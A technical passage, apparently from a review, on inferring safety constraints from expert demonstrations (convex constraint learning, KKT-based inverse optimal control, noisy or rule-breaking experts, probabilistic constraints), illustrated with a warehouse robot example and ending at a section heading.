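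Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, deal with gaps by treating everything outside the demonstrated range as unsafe. Their method, convex constraint learning, describes a policy π by a few features f(π), such as how much of the time a car is speeding. It assumes that every real rule limits a weighted sum of these features. If two drivers both keep within such a limit, any mixture of their behaviour does too, because an average of two numbers below a limit is also below it. The method therefore permits exactly the mixtures of the k demonstrated policies:

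$$\mathcal S=\Big\{\pi:\ f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,f(\pi_i),\quad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i=1\Big\}$$

Suppose the true rules let a driver speed for up to 20% of the time and follow too closely for up to 20%. One recorded driver speeds for 10% of the time and follows too closely for 2%, while another speeds for 2% and follows too closely for 14%. The method allows an even mixture of the two, which speeds for 6% of the time and follows too closely for 8%. It rejects a driver who does each for 12% of the time, although the true rules permit that. It also rejects a driver who never does either, because no mixture of the two recorded drivers has rates that low.

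In return, the method guarantees that every policy in the set is safe if the demonstrations are safe and their features are known exactly. The experts don't need to be optimal, and the learner doesn't need to know what reward they were pursuing. This removes a major source of false rules, because the learner no longer interprets an expert's choices by comparing them with a reward that may be wrong.

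Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside the mixtures, some combination of rewards and constraints makes all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe. The two warehouses with identical recordings had the same problem. This proof is a good argument for staying inside the set if a mistake could kill someone and the learner has no other information.

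Kim and colleagues object that such a robot may do very badly on a new task. For example, suppose the features are the individual moves on the warehouse floor. One recording goes from the left shelf through a crossing to the dock, and another from the right shelf through the same crossing to the packing table. A robot asked to go from the left shelf to the packing table would use only moves that the staff had demonstrated, but the method would forbid the trip because no mixture of the two recordings always visits the left shelf and never the dock.

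The geometry supports the objection too. When the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, the best point in a set of mixtures is always at a corner, and every corner is a demonstration. The method then does no better than choosing the best recorded policy for the new task. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this. In their experiments on ten-by-ten grids with 20 goals and limits on visits to ten cells, convex constraint learning did exactly as well as a baseline that chose the best demonstrated policy, with both the original goals and new ones. The two differed only when the dynamics changed. When 20% of moves were random in training and none were in testing, the baseline broke the limits and convex constraint learning did not.

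They also compared it with three methods that learn penalties, none of which learned safe policies on the grids. One reason is that a single shared penalty may be unable to represent a constraint. Suppose an agent has two actions and may use each at most half the time, so it must use them equally often. On one task the actions earn the same reward, and on another the second action earns 1 more. A penalty that makes the agent indifferent on the first task can't also make it indifferent on the second. Kim and colleagues point out that their method avoids this because it scales the constraint by a different λ for each task.

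The driving test looks like better evidence of generalisation. Simulated cars approached a four-way intersection under limits on speeding, following too closely, collisions and leaving the road. In all the demonstrations, the cars turned left or right, and the new task was to go straight. Cars using convex constraint learning drove safely and, with about 200 demonstrations, earned high rewards, while the baseline that reused demonstrated policies did much worse. They also drove safely among aggressive drivers after learning among defensive ones.

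A mixture of left and right turns contains no driving straight on. The method could still permit it because Lindner and colleagues gave the learner only the four safety features and left out the ones that record which way the car goes. They say that the method also works with all the features, given more numerous and more varied demonstrations. But if every demonstration is a turn, the feature for going straight is always zero, and adding more turns would never permit going straight. The method generalised because an engineer correctly judged that direction did not matter for safety.

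When the safe set was small, the search sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward. More demonstrations enlarge the set, and the expected loss shrinks to zero if the experts are optimal for varied rewards and future rewards come from the same distribution. The proof relies on an expert demonstrating each useful corner of the true safe set, and the number of corners can grow quickly as features are added. For a set with 16 corners, the bound requires about 1,840 demonstrations for a 95% chance of no loss, far more than the driving test needed.

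The disagreement is mostly about what else the learner may assume. Kim and colleagues rely on a known reward, a reasonable list of candidate constraints and future tasks that resemble the past ones. Lindner and colleagues need none of these for safety, but their features must capture everything dangerous and little else. If the experts are optimal, Lindner and colleagues can also identify some policies that must be unsafe, because the experts would otherwise have preferred them. Other policies can't be classified as safe or unsafe, and Lindner and colleagues suggest starting with these when asking for more demonstrations.

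Two methods from 2026 take intermediate positions. Papadopoulos and Vouros keep the estimated value of undemonstrated actions below that of demonstrated ones on average, which makes the robot less likely to take them but doesn't forbid them. Zhang and colleagues look for evidence beyond the demonstrations, but they fit their dynamics model only to the experts' movements, so the alternatives it generates must stay close to the recorded runs. In the warehouse, their method could provide evidence about the floor beside the main aisle, but not about a storeroom at the far end.

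## Which real prohibitions go missing because experts never came near them?

Nobody went to the storeroom, but staff went in and out of the dock all week. The recordings still contain no trace of the dock rule because it was never binding, meaning that nobody would have gained by breaking it. The same can happen with a rule as simple as a height limit.

### A platform, a shelf and a height limit

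Suppose a worker raises a lifting platform to a shelf 3 metres up, and a safety rule forbids going higher than b metres. The worker chooses the height x that solves

$$\min_x\ (x-3)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\le b$$

If the limit b is 2 metres, the worker stops at 2 metres. A learner that knows the shelf is at 3 metres can infer the limit, because the worker had no other reason to stop short. If b is 3 metres or more, the worker stops at the shelf. The recording would look the same with a limit of 3, 4 or 40 metres, so the learner can infer only that b is at least 3 metres.

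The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the solution of a well-behaved constrained problem must satisfy, make this precise. They attach a number λ, called a multiplier, to the limit:

$$2(x-3)+\lambda=0,\qquad x\le b,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,(x-b)=0$$

In the first condition, the pull towards the shelf and the push from the limit cancel out. The last condition, complementary slackness, requires λ or x − b to be zero, so the limit can push back only when the platform is at the limit.

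With b = 2, the solution is x = 2 and λ = 2. The multiplier λ is the rate at which the worker's cost falls as the limit rises, so raising the limit by a centimetre would reduce the cost by about 0.02. With b = 4, the solution is x = 3 and λ = 0, and the worker's behaviour doesn't depend on b. If b is exactly 3, the platform touches the limit, but λ is still zero because the worker would have stopped there without the limit.

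Now suppose the true limit is 4 metres, and a robot that learned from the 3-metre shelf has to serve a new shelf at 6 metres:

| What the robot has learned | Where it stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of 3 metres | 3 metres | A spurious constraint costs it a metre of permitted height |
| No limit | 6 metres | A missing constraint puts it 2 metres above the real limit |
| The true limit of 4 metres | 4 metres | As close as the rule permits |

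All three rules fit the original recording perfectly. A recording of a worker at the new shelf would show which one is correct, because the worker would stop at 4 metres, where the multiplier is 2 × (6 − 4) = 4.

### Running the calculation backwards

Control engineers use the KKT conditions in reverse, taking the expert's path as given and solving for the limits and multipliers. The method in *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger, 2018) first draws candidate limits as tightly as possible around the recorded data, then solves for the multipliers and keeps a candidate only if its multipliers add up to more than a threshold. On the platform, the candidate "no higher than 3 metres" has a multiplier of zero, so the method would drop it. This stops the edge of the data from becoming a spurious constraint, but the method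 also learns nothing about real limits that didn't bind.

A pendulum simulation by Menner and colleagues shows both effects. The motor could apply at most 5 newton-metres of torque in either direction, and the method learned from two-second segments of the motion. Segments that began in the first 0.96 seconds included a period at the upper limit, and the method identified that limit correctly. In later segments, the torque stayed below 5. The method correctly did not treat the highest observed torque as a limit, but it could not detect the real one. The torque in the other direction never reached its limit in any segment, so Menner and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of that limit.

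A learner can also label a state "unsure" instead of safe or unsafe. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, check whether any rule that fits the demonstrations would forbid a state and whether any would allow it. If all the fitting rules agree, the state is guaranteed safe or guaranteed unsafe. If they disagree, it is unsure. These guarantees depend on the demonstrations being locally optimal and the learner knowing the general form of the rule. In the 3-metre shelf example, heights up to 3 metres are guaranteed safe and anything higher is unsure.

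That answer is accurate, but it doesn't determine where a robot sent to the 6-metre shelf should stop. The robot stops at 3 metres if it enters only guaranteed safe states, and goes to 6 if it avoids only guaranteed unsafe ones. The paper offers the looser policy as a fallback for when the planner can't find a route through the guaranteed safe states.

All of this depends on knowing what the expert wanted. A worker who stops at 2 metres may be obeying a limit or serving a shelf there. Chou and colleagues compared two sets of possible cost functions for the same obstacle. The first had 20 adjustable parameters, but every function penalised long paths, and the method still recovered the whole obstacle. The second had only two parameters, but they could be negative, so the expert might have wanted a long path, and the method could not guarantee that any state was safe or unsafe. The method can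 therefore work despite considerable uncertainty about the cost function, as long as no possible function rewards the detour itself.

Papadimitriou and Li show in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) that a learner can recover constraints exactly if it knows how many there are and in which states each one binds. They call these assumptions strong and design their method for cases where the learner knows neither. Liu and colleagues still list the conditions for identifying a constraint among the field's long-term open questions.

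### A forbidden move that nobody wanted

In the grid experiment from *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm missed only one constraint, a rule against moving diagonally up and to the left.

On an open nine-by-nine grid, the trip from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right takes eight moves. Any route with an up-left step takes at least ten, because the agent has to regain the column it lost. Sensible agents would hardly ever use this move even if it were allowed, so under the evidence formula, its absence from the demonstrations is almost no evidence that it is prohibited. More demonstrations of the same trip would not bring the move above the algorithm's threshold.

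The omission is harmless until the task changes. On an open grid, the shortest route from the bottom-right corner to the top-left is eight up-left moves, and the best route without them takes 16 moves. A robot following the learned rules would take the shorter route and violate the real prohibition on up-left moves at every step.

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this omission follows from how researchers usually define the problem. They look for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the expert, and they sort the actions in each state into three groups:

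- Expert-consistent actions are those the expert takes.
- Constraint-violating actions are those the expert avoids even though they would bring more reward.
- Non-critical actions are those the expert avoids and that would bring no more reward.

Only the constraint-violating actions end up forbidden. The up-left move is non-critical on the original trip, so even a perfect algorithm with unlimited recordings of that trip would not forbid it.

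The same definition would prevent the false ban at the pillar, where both sides bring equal reward. However, the paper is inconsistent about ties. Under its formal conditions, an equally good action that the expert avoids is non-critical, but according to its informal explanation, an equally good route that the expert avoids must break a rule.

Limits on average cost can also go undetected, because an expert with no reason to exceed the allowance may not use all of it. If drivers may speed for up to 20% of the time and a driver in no hurry speeds for 5%, the recordings show only that the allowance is at least 5%.

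### How much of an obstacle a shortcut can reveal

Even when a rule constrains what the expert does, the demonstrations usually reveal only part of what it forbids. The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues looks for routes that would have met the expert's objective better than the demonstrated one. Any such route that obeys the known limits on movement, start and goal must pass through something forbidden. To find these routes, the method starts with a valid one, changes it by a random amount in a random direction, keeps the result if it is still better than the demonstration, and repeats.

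The method then divides the space into cells and looks for a map that fits both kinds of route. If O(z) is 1 for a forbidden cell and 0 for an allowed one, the map must satisfy

$$\sum_{z\in\text{demonstration}}O(z)=0,\qquad \sum_{z\in\text{cheaper route}}O(z)\ge 1$$

A long shortcut is weak evidence because any of its cells could be forbidden. If it crosses ten unknown cells, there are 1,024 ways to label them as allowed or forbidden, and the shortcut rules out only the one in which all ten are allowed. Chou and colleagues therefore change only a short piece of the demonstration. If the new route enters only one unknown cell, that cell must be forbidden.

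This argument also limits what the method can learn. To prove that a state is unsafe, the method needs a cheaper route on which every other state is known to be safe. The unsafe state must therefore be a single step away from a safe one. If the robot moves at most Δx per step, the set of states that it can prove unsafe, 𝒜, satisfies

$$\mathcal A\subseteq\{x\in U:\ \text{distance from }x\text{ to the edge of }U\le\Delta x\}$$

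If a robot moves at most 10 centimetres per step, at most the outer 19% of a two-metre-square pallet stack can be proved unsafe. If the robot's motion is treated as continuous, only the edge of the stack can be.

The method often can't learn the whole outer layer either. If it could, the missing interior would matter little, because a robot with the same step size could not jump over the layer. But when the expert minimises distance, every shortcut through the middle of a long straight wall enters more than one forbidden state, so the method can't prove that any particular state there is forbidden. A vehicle that can't turn sharply also has fewer possible shortcuts, so the method can learn less from its routes.

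Chou and colleagues fill some of these gaps by preferring maps in which neighbouring cells match. This improved the maps in their experiments, but the cells filled in this way are not guaranteed to be correct. Describing the rule by a feature such as steepness, rather than cell by cell, can work better. In one test, a robot on hilly ground had to stay on slopes below 0.05, and the method recovered this limit exactly from one demonstration. Because the limit applied everywhere, the method did not have to learn each hillside separately.

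The 2018 method assumes that the expert found the best of all permitted routes. Chou and colleagues' 2020 method assumes only that no small change would improve the expert's route, which is more realistic for people. They prove that, given complete information about better routes, the weaker assumption can never make more of an obstacle learnable. In one example, the method could prove a solid area unsafe under the stronger assumption. Under the weaker one, a wall of zero thickness touching the middle of each path was enough to explain the detours, so the method could not prove any area unsafe. But in practice, sampling finds only some of the better routes, and the 2020 method learned more than the 2018 method about a simulated quadrotor's constraints.

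### Better alternatives from a learned model

Both of these methods need the equations of motion. Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 method uses a fitted model instead. To find alternatives that beat the expert, it takes 24 consecutive steps at a time, creates 64 noisy versions of the expert's actions, and scores each by its predicted reward over those steps plus an estimate of later reward. The neural network learns to mark the versions that outscore the expert as unsafe, while a separate term based on the KKT conditions encourages it to mark the demonstrated states as safe.

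The estimate of future reward prevents the method from mistaking a short-term gain for a better run, such as when a robot speeds up and then gets stuck. In the lemma behind the method, the score for H steps is

$$J=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(x_h,u_h)+\gamma^H V^*(x_H)$$

Here x is the state, u is the action and V* is the most reward the robot can still earn without breaking a rule. If the expert's run is the best one permitted, any alternative with a higher J must contain a forbidden step among its H steps.

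The method has to estimate both the motion and V*, so Zhang and colleagues checked its choices against the true rules in five simulated robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the chosen alternatives contained a real violation. Some violations took several steps to develop. In the half-cheetah task, none of the chosen alternatives broke the limit on backward movement at the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last step.

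They also tested the two parts of the method separately. The table shows the share of recorded movements, from a mixed dataset, that each learned rule would allow:

| Robot and what the rule limits | True rule | KKT only | Alternatives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
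| Half-cheetah, position | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

The KKT part alone was too permissive in four of the five tasks, because it learned only from permitted behaviour. The alternatives alone produced a rule that forbade everything. Combining the two brought the shares closer to the true ones on average, but the result was still too strict in every task. Even when a share is close to the true one, the rule can forbid some allowed states and allow some forbidden ones. With the hopper, the full method gave a forbidden state a higher unsafe score than an allowed one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

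The method still did much better than ICSDICE. Of the four mazes, its lead was largest in the one with a disk-shaped obstacle, where its overlap with the true unsafe set was 0.815, compared with 0.428 for ICSDICE. Robots that planned routes with the new maps also spent less time in forbidden areas in all four mazes.

In the five robot tasks, policies trained with the new constraints committed 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's. The ant with a speed limit improved most, from 87.5 violating steps per thousand to 2.8. The half-cheetah improved least, from 83 to 54.3, which is still more than 5% of steps. Average reward rose in two tasks but fell somewhat in the other three as the policies became safer. The constraint learner used only expert demonstrations, but the later policy training also used the mixed dataset, which includes unsafe behaviour.

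If an engineer already knows the form of a rule and needs only a number, one recording can be enough. Zhang and colleagues used a learned model of the motion and the KKT conditions to estimate how far back the half-cheetah could go. They got −2.98, close to the true limit of −3, while ICSDICE got −1.23 and so forbade the safe ground between −3 and −1.23. For the ant, which had the same limit, Zhang and colleagues' estimate was less accurate. It was too strict at −2.05, while ICSDICE's was too lax at −3.99.

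### Why the dock rule stays hidden

All five robot tasks limit something the robot has a reason to do. For example, the ant earns reward for moving forward, so an alternative that earns more reward tends to break its speed limit. The dock rule does not work this way in the recorded week, for two reasons.

One reason is that no truck arrived. The method starts from recorded states and changes what the staff do, but nothing they do would make a truck appear, so none of the alternatives could include someone entering the dock while a truck was reversing.

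The other reason is that the method discards alternatives that earn less reward than the demonstration, which would be a problem even if a truck had reversed into the dock every hour. Suppose a packer takes 12 seconds to carry a parcel from a shelf to the packing table, and going through the dock would take 20. The detour would break the rule if a truck was reversing, but the method would discard it because it earns less. The lemma does not work in reverse, because an alternative that breaks a rule need not earn more. Keeping less rewarding alternatives would not solve the problem, because the method would then mark the east aisle and every other slow but safe route as forbidden.

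The method can detect the rule when obeying it lowers the expert's reward. Suppose a packer brings a parcel to the dock just as a truck starts to reverse, and waits 30 seconds instead of going straight in. If the recorded state includes the truck, the method could generate the trajectory without the wait, calculate that it has a higher reward, and mark it as unsafe.

Qiu and colleagues create such situations on purpose. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to the places where earlier demonstrations pressed against a limit, and draw several plausible boundaries from it. On each boundary, they find the point where the model is least certain and choose a start and a goal that should make the expert's shortest route press against the boundary there. They then ask for a demonstration and update the model.

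For a simulated quadcopter avoiding an hourglass-shaped obstacle, this method classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points correctly, compared with 94.2% when the starts and goals were random. With a simpler wheeled robot and three other obstacles, its accuracy was 99.6% to 100%, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for random starts and goals. Most of the improvement was near the edges of the obstacles.

The requests can be risky because the most informative starts and goals are often close to an unknown boundary. In these experiments, the method could request a position with only a 55% chance of being safe under its model, or 30% for some starts. In a real building, someone would need to check each request before a person or robot carried it out.

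Choosing starts and goals also would not control when a truck arrives. The method could test the dock rule only if "truck reversing" were on its list of conditions to vary, and an engineer who thought to list it would probably already suspect the rule.

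## What happens when the experts sometimes break the rule?

The rule against crossing the wet floor should be much easier to learn than the dock rule, because crossing saves time and so the staff's detours are informative. But the earlier calculations left out one run in which a colleague in a hurry cut across a corner of the wet floor.

Suppose that in one of 20 recordings a person steps on the corner of a wet floor, while in the other 19 people walk round it. Scobee and Sastry use a hard likelihood, which falls to zero after a single violation. The true rule, "never step on the wet floor", therefore has a probability of exactly zero. A higher prior probability does not help, because it is multiplied by zero. The learner has to settle for a weaker rule, which at best forbids all of the wet floor except the corner.

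If the staff sometimes break the rule, the robot will break it more often than they did. Suppose the trip takes 10.5 seconds across the corner, 11 by the main aisle and 13 by the east aisle, and that the corner is open while the rest of the wet floor is closed. Under the exponential model, 59% of runs cross the corner. A robot that always takes the fastest permitted route crosses it every time.

### Allowing for a few violations

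An obvious repair is to assume that people break a real rule in some share ε of runs. If the rule exists, each recording crosses the forbidden place with probability ε. If it doesn't, each recording crosses with the predicted probability p. When k of N recordings cross, the evidence for the rule in nats is

$$k\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{p}+(N-k)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}$$

Setting ε to zero gives the hard likelihood again. For 20 recordings, p = 0.3 and a prior probability of 1%, the numbers are:

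| Recordings that cross | Nats for the rule, ε = 0 | Nats for the rule, ε = 0.05 | Probability that the rule is real, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 82% |
| 1 | −∞ | 4.0 | 36% |
| 2 | −∞ | 1.9 | 6.4% |
| 3 | −∞ | −0.2 | 0.8% |

Tolerating occasional crossings lowers the evidence for the rule by one nat when no recording crosses, and each crossing lowers it by about 2.1 nats more. The evidence counts against the rule when more than about 14.6% of recordings cross, regardless of how many recordings there are.

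Neural versions of the likelihood have a similar tolerance because they give each run a score between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. If one run in 20 crosses a place with p = 0.3, the best-fitting score for that run is 0.12 (ignoring any penalty on the size of the unsafe set), and the fit is exactly as good as with ε = 0.05. If six of the 20 runs cross, the number expected without a rule, the best-fitting score is 1 and no rule is learned.

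The October 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues has a strict version and a tolerant version. The strict version applies when an engineer knows the form of the rule, and it requires the learned limit to allow every recorded step. If the true limit were −3 and one run strayed to −3.4, the learned limit would have to be −3.4 or lower. The tolerant version uses a neural network and replaces this requirement with a squared penalty, so a few bad steps among thousands have little effect.

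### The same tolerance lets habits in

The formula treats an exception to a habit the same way as a violation of a rule. At the pillar, where p is 0.5, the hard likelihood rules out the false ban as soon as one person passes on the right. But with ε = 0.05, 19 passes on the left and one on the right still favour the ban by 9.9 nats, a factor of about 20,000. Even four exceptions in 20 leave the ban favoured.

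More recordings do not fix this. If the staff have only a two-second dislike of the right-hand side, so that about 12% of them go right, 20 recordings would usually be enough to rule out the ban under the hard likelihood. With the tolerance, each recording instead adds an average of 0.29 nats of evidence for the ban, so 100 recordings would add about 29 nats.

Tolerating violations can also cause real rules to be missed. If only 3% of runs would cross a place without a rule against it, then a rule that experts break in 5% of runs predicts more crossings than no rule at all, so seeing no crossings is slight evidence against the rule.

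Gaurav (2025), in *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, found a related effect on two seven-by-seven grids. In this method, the engineer sets a limit on the average total cost of the expert's runs. When Gaurav raised the limit from 0.99 to 2.99 and then 5.99, the learner marked more squares as costly, and the learned costs moved further from the true ones. A higher limit lets the learner assign a cost to squares that the expert regularly uses.

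### Clumsiness, poor routes and deliberate shortcuts

How much a tolerance helps depends on why the demonstrations are imperfect. Clumsy experts try to follow the rule but sometimes slip. These violations are most likely near the rule's boundary and usually bring no reward, so they mainly blur the boundary.

Learners that only need to do well at a task can tolerate many mistakes in the demonstrations. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025), an imitation learner for the video game BeamRider averaged 11,453 points with clean demonstrations and 10,735 when half of the demonstrated actions were random. Occasional mistakes have little effect on a game score because it depends on thousands of actions. They spoil the evidence for a prohibition much more easily, because that evidence is that something never, or almost never, happens.

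An expert who takes a poor route without breaking any rule can still lead a method to infer a false one. If a packer takes the 13-second east aisle while the 11-second main aisle is free, a method that looks for alternatives better than the expert's run will infer that the main aisle may be forbidden. Assuming that experts break the rule at some rate doesn't help, because the packer didn't break it. It helps more to ignore alternatives that are only slightly better, as Chou and colleagues did with the robot arm. Li and colleagues treat competent people with restrictive controls as a separate problem from noisy experts. Those people make the same detours every time, so more recordings would not average the detours out.

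Deliberate rule-breaking does the most damage because people break a rule where they gain most from doing so, and those are the places where keeping it would have been the best evidence that the rule exists. Suppose staff treat crossing the wet floor as if it added four seconds to their trip. If there is one alternative route, the exponential model predicts that 4.7% will cross when crossing saves one second, 27% when it saves three and 73% when it saves five, so no single value of ε fits all three cases.

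In an extreme case, the demonstrations break the rule most of the time. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the simulated ant's speed, its tilt and how fast its hip joints move. Of the 26,594 observations in the demonstrations, 85.8% break at least one limit, because agile movement involves all three. A learner with only these demonstrations would have good reason to treat such movement as allowed. The paper's method instead starts from known limits and places corrections at the observations that break them.

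### When most demonstrations contain a violation

In their benchmark of simulated robots, Liu and colleagues normally discard any run in which the trained expert breaks the hidden rule. For one test, they had the experts take random actions and kept the violating runs, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation.

The policies trained on these demonstrations broke the true rule more often and earned less reward before breaking it. The methods that degraded most were a plain classifier trained to separate the experts' steps from the policy's and an adversarial method that subtracts a large penalty from the reward wherever the learned score is low. The neural maximum-likelihood method degraded least, until its performance dropped sharply at 80%. Its built-in tolerance may partly explain its smaller decline before that point, but the classifier also produces graded scores,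 and Liu and colleagues did not test the explanation.

The test is milder than the percentages suggest. A half-cheetah run lasts up to 1,000 steps and counts as violating if a single step breaks the rule, so even when 80% of runs are violating, the share of steps that break it could be far lower. The violations also come from random actions, which resemble clumsy mistakes more than deliberate rule-breaking for gain. Liu and colleagues leave robustness to violations as a challenge for future work.

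Liu and colleagues also tested random dynamics by adding noise to the robots' movements at every step. The methods generally worked until the noise level reached about 0.1. With milder noise, the maximum-likelihood method and the classifier learned stricter constraints, and their policies broke the true rule less often. The researchers regard this as a benefit of the noise, but the constraints may not be more accurate, since forbidding safe ground next to the real limit would also reduce violations.

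Gaurav measured accuracy directly, on a grid where some moves slipped in a random direction. The learned costs were more accurate when 10% of moves slipped than when none did, but the mean squared error then rose from 0.02 with 10% slipping to 0.03 with 30% and 0.08 with 50%. An error of 0.08 is equivalent to getting about four of the 49 squares completely wrong. According to Gaurav, a little slipping leads to more squares being explored, while a lot makes the demonstrations too noisy.

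### A noisy expert and a safe robot

Kim and colleagues' single-task game requires the robot only to be as safe as the expert, so the expert's occasional violations do not eliminate the true rule from consideration.

They tested this with 20 runs of the ant, adding Gaussian noise to the expert's actions at every step. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.7 in the speed-limit test and 0.5 in the test with a boundary across the floor. The method no longer recovered either constraint exactly, but the robot was as safe as the noisy expert and earned more reward. This agrees with their theorem, which does not assume that the expert earns the most reward possible. (Kim and colleagues thank an anonymous reviewer for pointing this out.)

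However, "as safe as the expert" can be a low standard. If noise pushes the expert over the speed limit in 10% of steps, the theorem allows the robot to speed equally often, and the robot can pick the steps where speeding increases its reward most.

The multi-task version lacks this tolerance because it is limited to constraints that none of the experts break. If costs cannot be negative, a violation by the expert on just one task eliminates the true rule. Pooling tasks can therefore remove the ban on the wet floor after one careless crossing, just as it removes the ban on the east aisle after one legitimate visit.

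### Rules that hold on average or in most runs

The rule itself can also include a tolerance. A soft constraint, for example, limits only the average cost. Gaurav calls this an expected constraint and contrasts it with a probabilistic constraint, which requires the total cost G of a run to be at most β in at least a fraction δ of runs. If δ is 1, this second kind allows no exceptions.

Suppose a constraint limits the time packers spend on the wet floor. If 19 packers avoid it and one stands there for 40 seconds, the average is two seconds, the same as if all 20 had spent two seconds there. An expected constraint with a limit of two seconds permits both cases, but a probabilistic constraint that requires at least 95% of runs to stay below one second permits only the first.

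An expected constraint can enforce a probabilistic one if the limit is strict enough. Gaurav proves that when costs are never negative,

$$\mathbb E[G]\le\beta(1-\delta)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(G\le\beta)\ge\delta$$

If more than a share 1 − δ of runs had a cost above β, those runs alone would push the average cost above β(1 − δ). Keeping the average at or below half a second therefore ensures that at least 95% of runs stay within ten seconds.

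This allows engineers to reuse a method for expected constraints, but the result is usually stricter than necessary. Gaurav compared it with a method that learns the probabilistic constraint directly:

| Test | Target share of runs within the limit | Share achieved, strict average | Share achieved, direct | Cost error, strict average | Cost error, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 60% | 86% | 72% | 0.08 | 0.07 |
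| Balancing a pole | 70% | 95% | 71% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Ant | 70% | 85% | 72% | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Half-cheetah | 50% | 72% | 61% | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The shares show how often each policy kept within its own learned constraint, so they do not measure safety under the true constraint. The direct method came closer to the target in all four tests and learned more accurate costs in three of them. The figures are averages of five training runs, and some results varied widely between runs.

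Learning the probabilistic constraint directly helps most when some violations are unavoidable. In another grid, the forbidden region overlapped the starting area, so some runs broke the rule before the first move. The constraint was hard to recover under the strict average limit, but the direct method, with a target of 60%, found a suitable one.

An engineer still has to choose β and δ in advance, and this choice affects which rule the method learns. Gaurav used recordings of German highway traffic to learn a constraint relating a car's speed to the gap in front. The learned unsafe region overlapped the drivers' behaviour with δ = 0.5 but not with δ = 0.9. Nobody knows the true constraint for this traffic, so we cannot tell from the data which value is better.

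### When the recording is wrong

Sometimes the expert follows the rule, but sensor error makes it look broken. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) models this by treating each recording as an optimal run plus random measurement error that averages to zero.

Measurement errors matter most when a rule is binding, because the expert is then right at the limit. If workers stop the lifting platform exactly at a two-metre limit, about half of the readings will be above it. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, a learner that must allow every reading would typically set the limit about 9 centimetres too high after 20 recordings and 13 centimetres too high after 100. Setting the limit at the average of 20 readings would typically put it off by about 1 centimetre.

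*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) applies a similar idea to rules about order. Its learner receives runs labelled good or bad and assumes that each record may contain up to k errors. It lists every version of a run within k changes of the record, then looks for a short formula that gives at least one version of each run the correct label. The formula may also fail on a set share of the runs, between 14% and 25% in the tests. The lists grow quickly with k, from 31 versions when k is 1 to 466 when k is 2 for a ten-step run with three possible events.

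In tests with six common formulas, the method recovered part of the true formula in five cases but never the exact formula. With one corrupted step, it turned "x never happens" into "x does not happen at the first step". In the warehouse, a ban on entering the dock would become a ban on starting there. An earlier method, which allows for wrong labels but not wrong events, returned "x always happens", the opposite of the true rule. The new method also made rules too strict. It turned "x eventually happens" into "x happens at the first step", which forbids every run where x happens only later. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary.

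Labels for bad runs can help even when some are wrong. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns costs by comparing bags, or groups of run segments. One bag comes from runs marked as bad and the other from unlabelled runs. The method trains the cost function to give the first bag a higher average cost. Suppose 60% of segments from the bad runs contain a violation, compared with 20% of the others. A perfect cost function would score a single bad-run segment above a single unlabelled one only 48% of the time. With 25 segments in each bag, the first bag would have the higher average more than 99% of the time.

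*OSIL* (2026) also learns costs from runs marked as bad, and reports that it still works when some of those runs were harmless. Its main limitation is that the unlabelled data must include many high-reward runs. The warehouse recordings lack the labels that either method would need. A supervisor would have to notice that a colleague had cut the corner and mark that run as bad.

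## How do these rules fail in a new task, machine or environment?

After the recorded week, the company may give the warehouse robot different orders, replace it with a heavier machine or move it to another building. New orders change the reward, and therefore which rules are worth breaking. A new machine changes the dynamics, so it may be unable to avoid an accident in states where the old machine could still have stopped. In a new building, the same measurements can correspond to different situations, so the same rule can forbid different things.

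### A new reward

The robot's false bans on the right side of the pillar and on the east aisle caused no problems during the recorded week. But when a customer later orders something from the east aisle, the robot can't fetch it, however valuable the order. The false walls in Kim and colleagues' maze had the same effect when they covered seven of the ten goals.

The missing dock rule was harmless that week because no truck came. Suppose the robot's next job is to unload trucks as they arrive, and waiting for a truck to stop takes 30 seconds. The robot hasn't learned to wait, so it drives in before the truck stops. Staff would soon notice the false ban because it leaves an order unfilled, but the missing rule is easier to overlook because it makes the robot faster.

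Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee for hard constraints in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a forbidden action would have earned the expert more reward in the old task and would also earn more in the new one, the learned ban prevents it in the new task, even if the rewards and dynamics have changed. The guarantee does not cover forbidden actions that would earn more reward only in the new task, such as entering the dock, because the rule against them was not binding in the demonstrations. It also does not limit false bans.

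### Folding the rule into the reward

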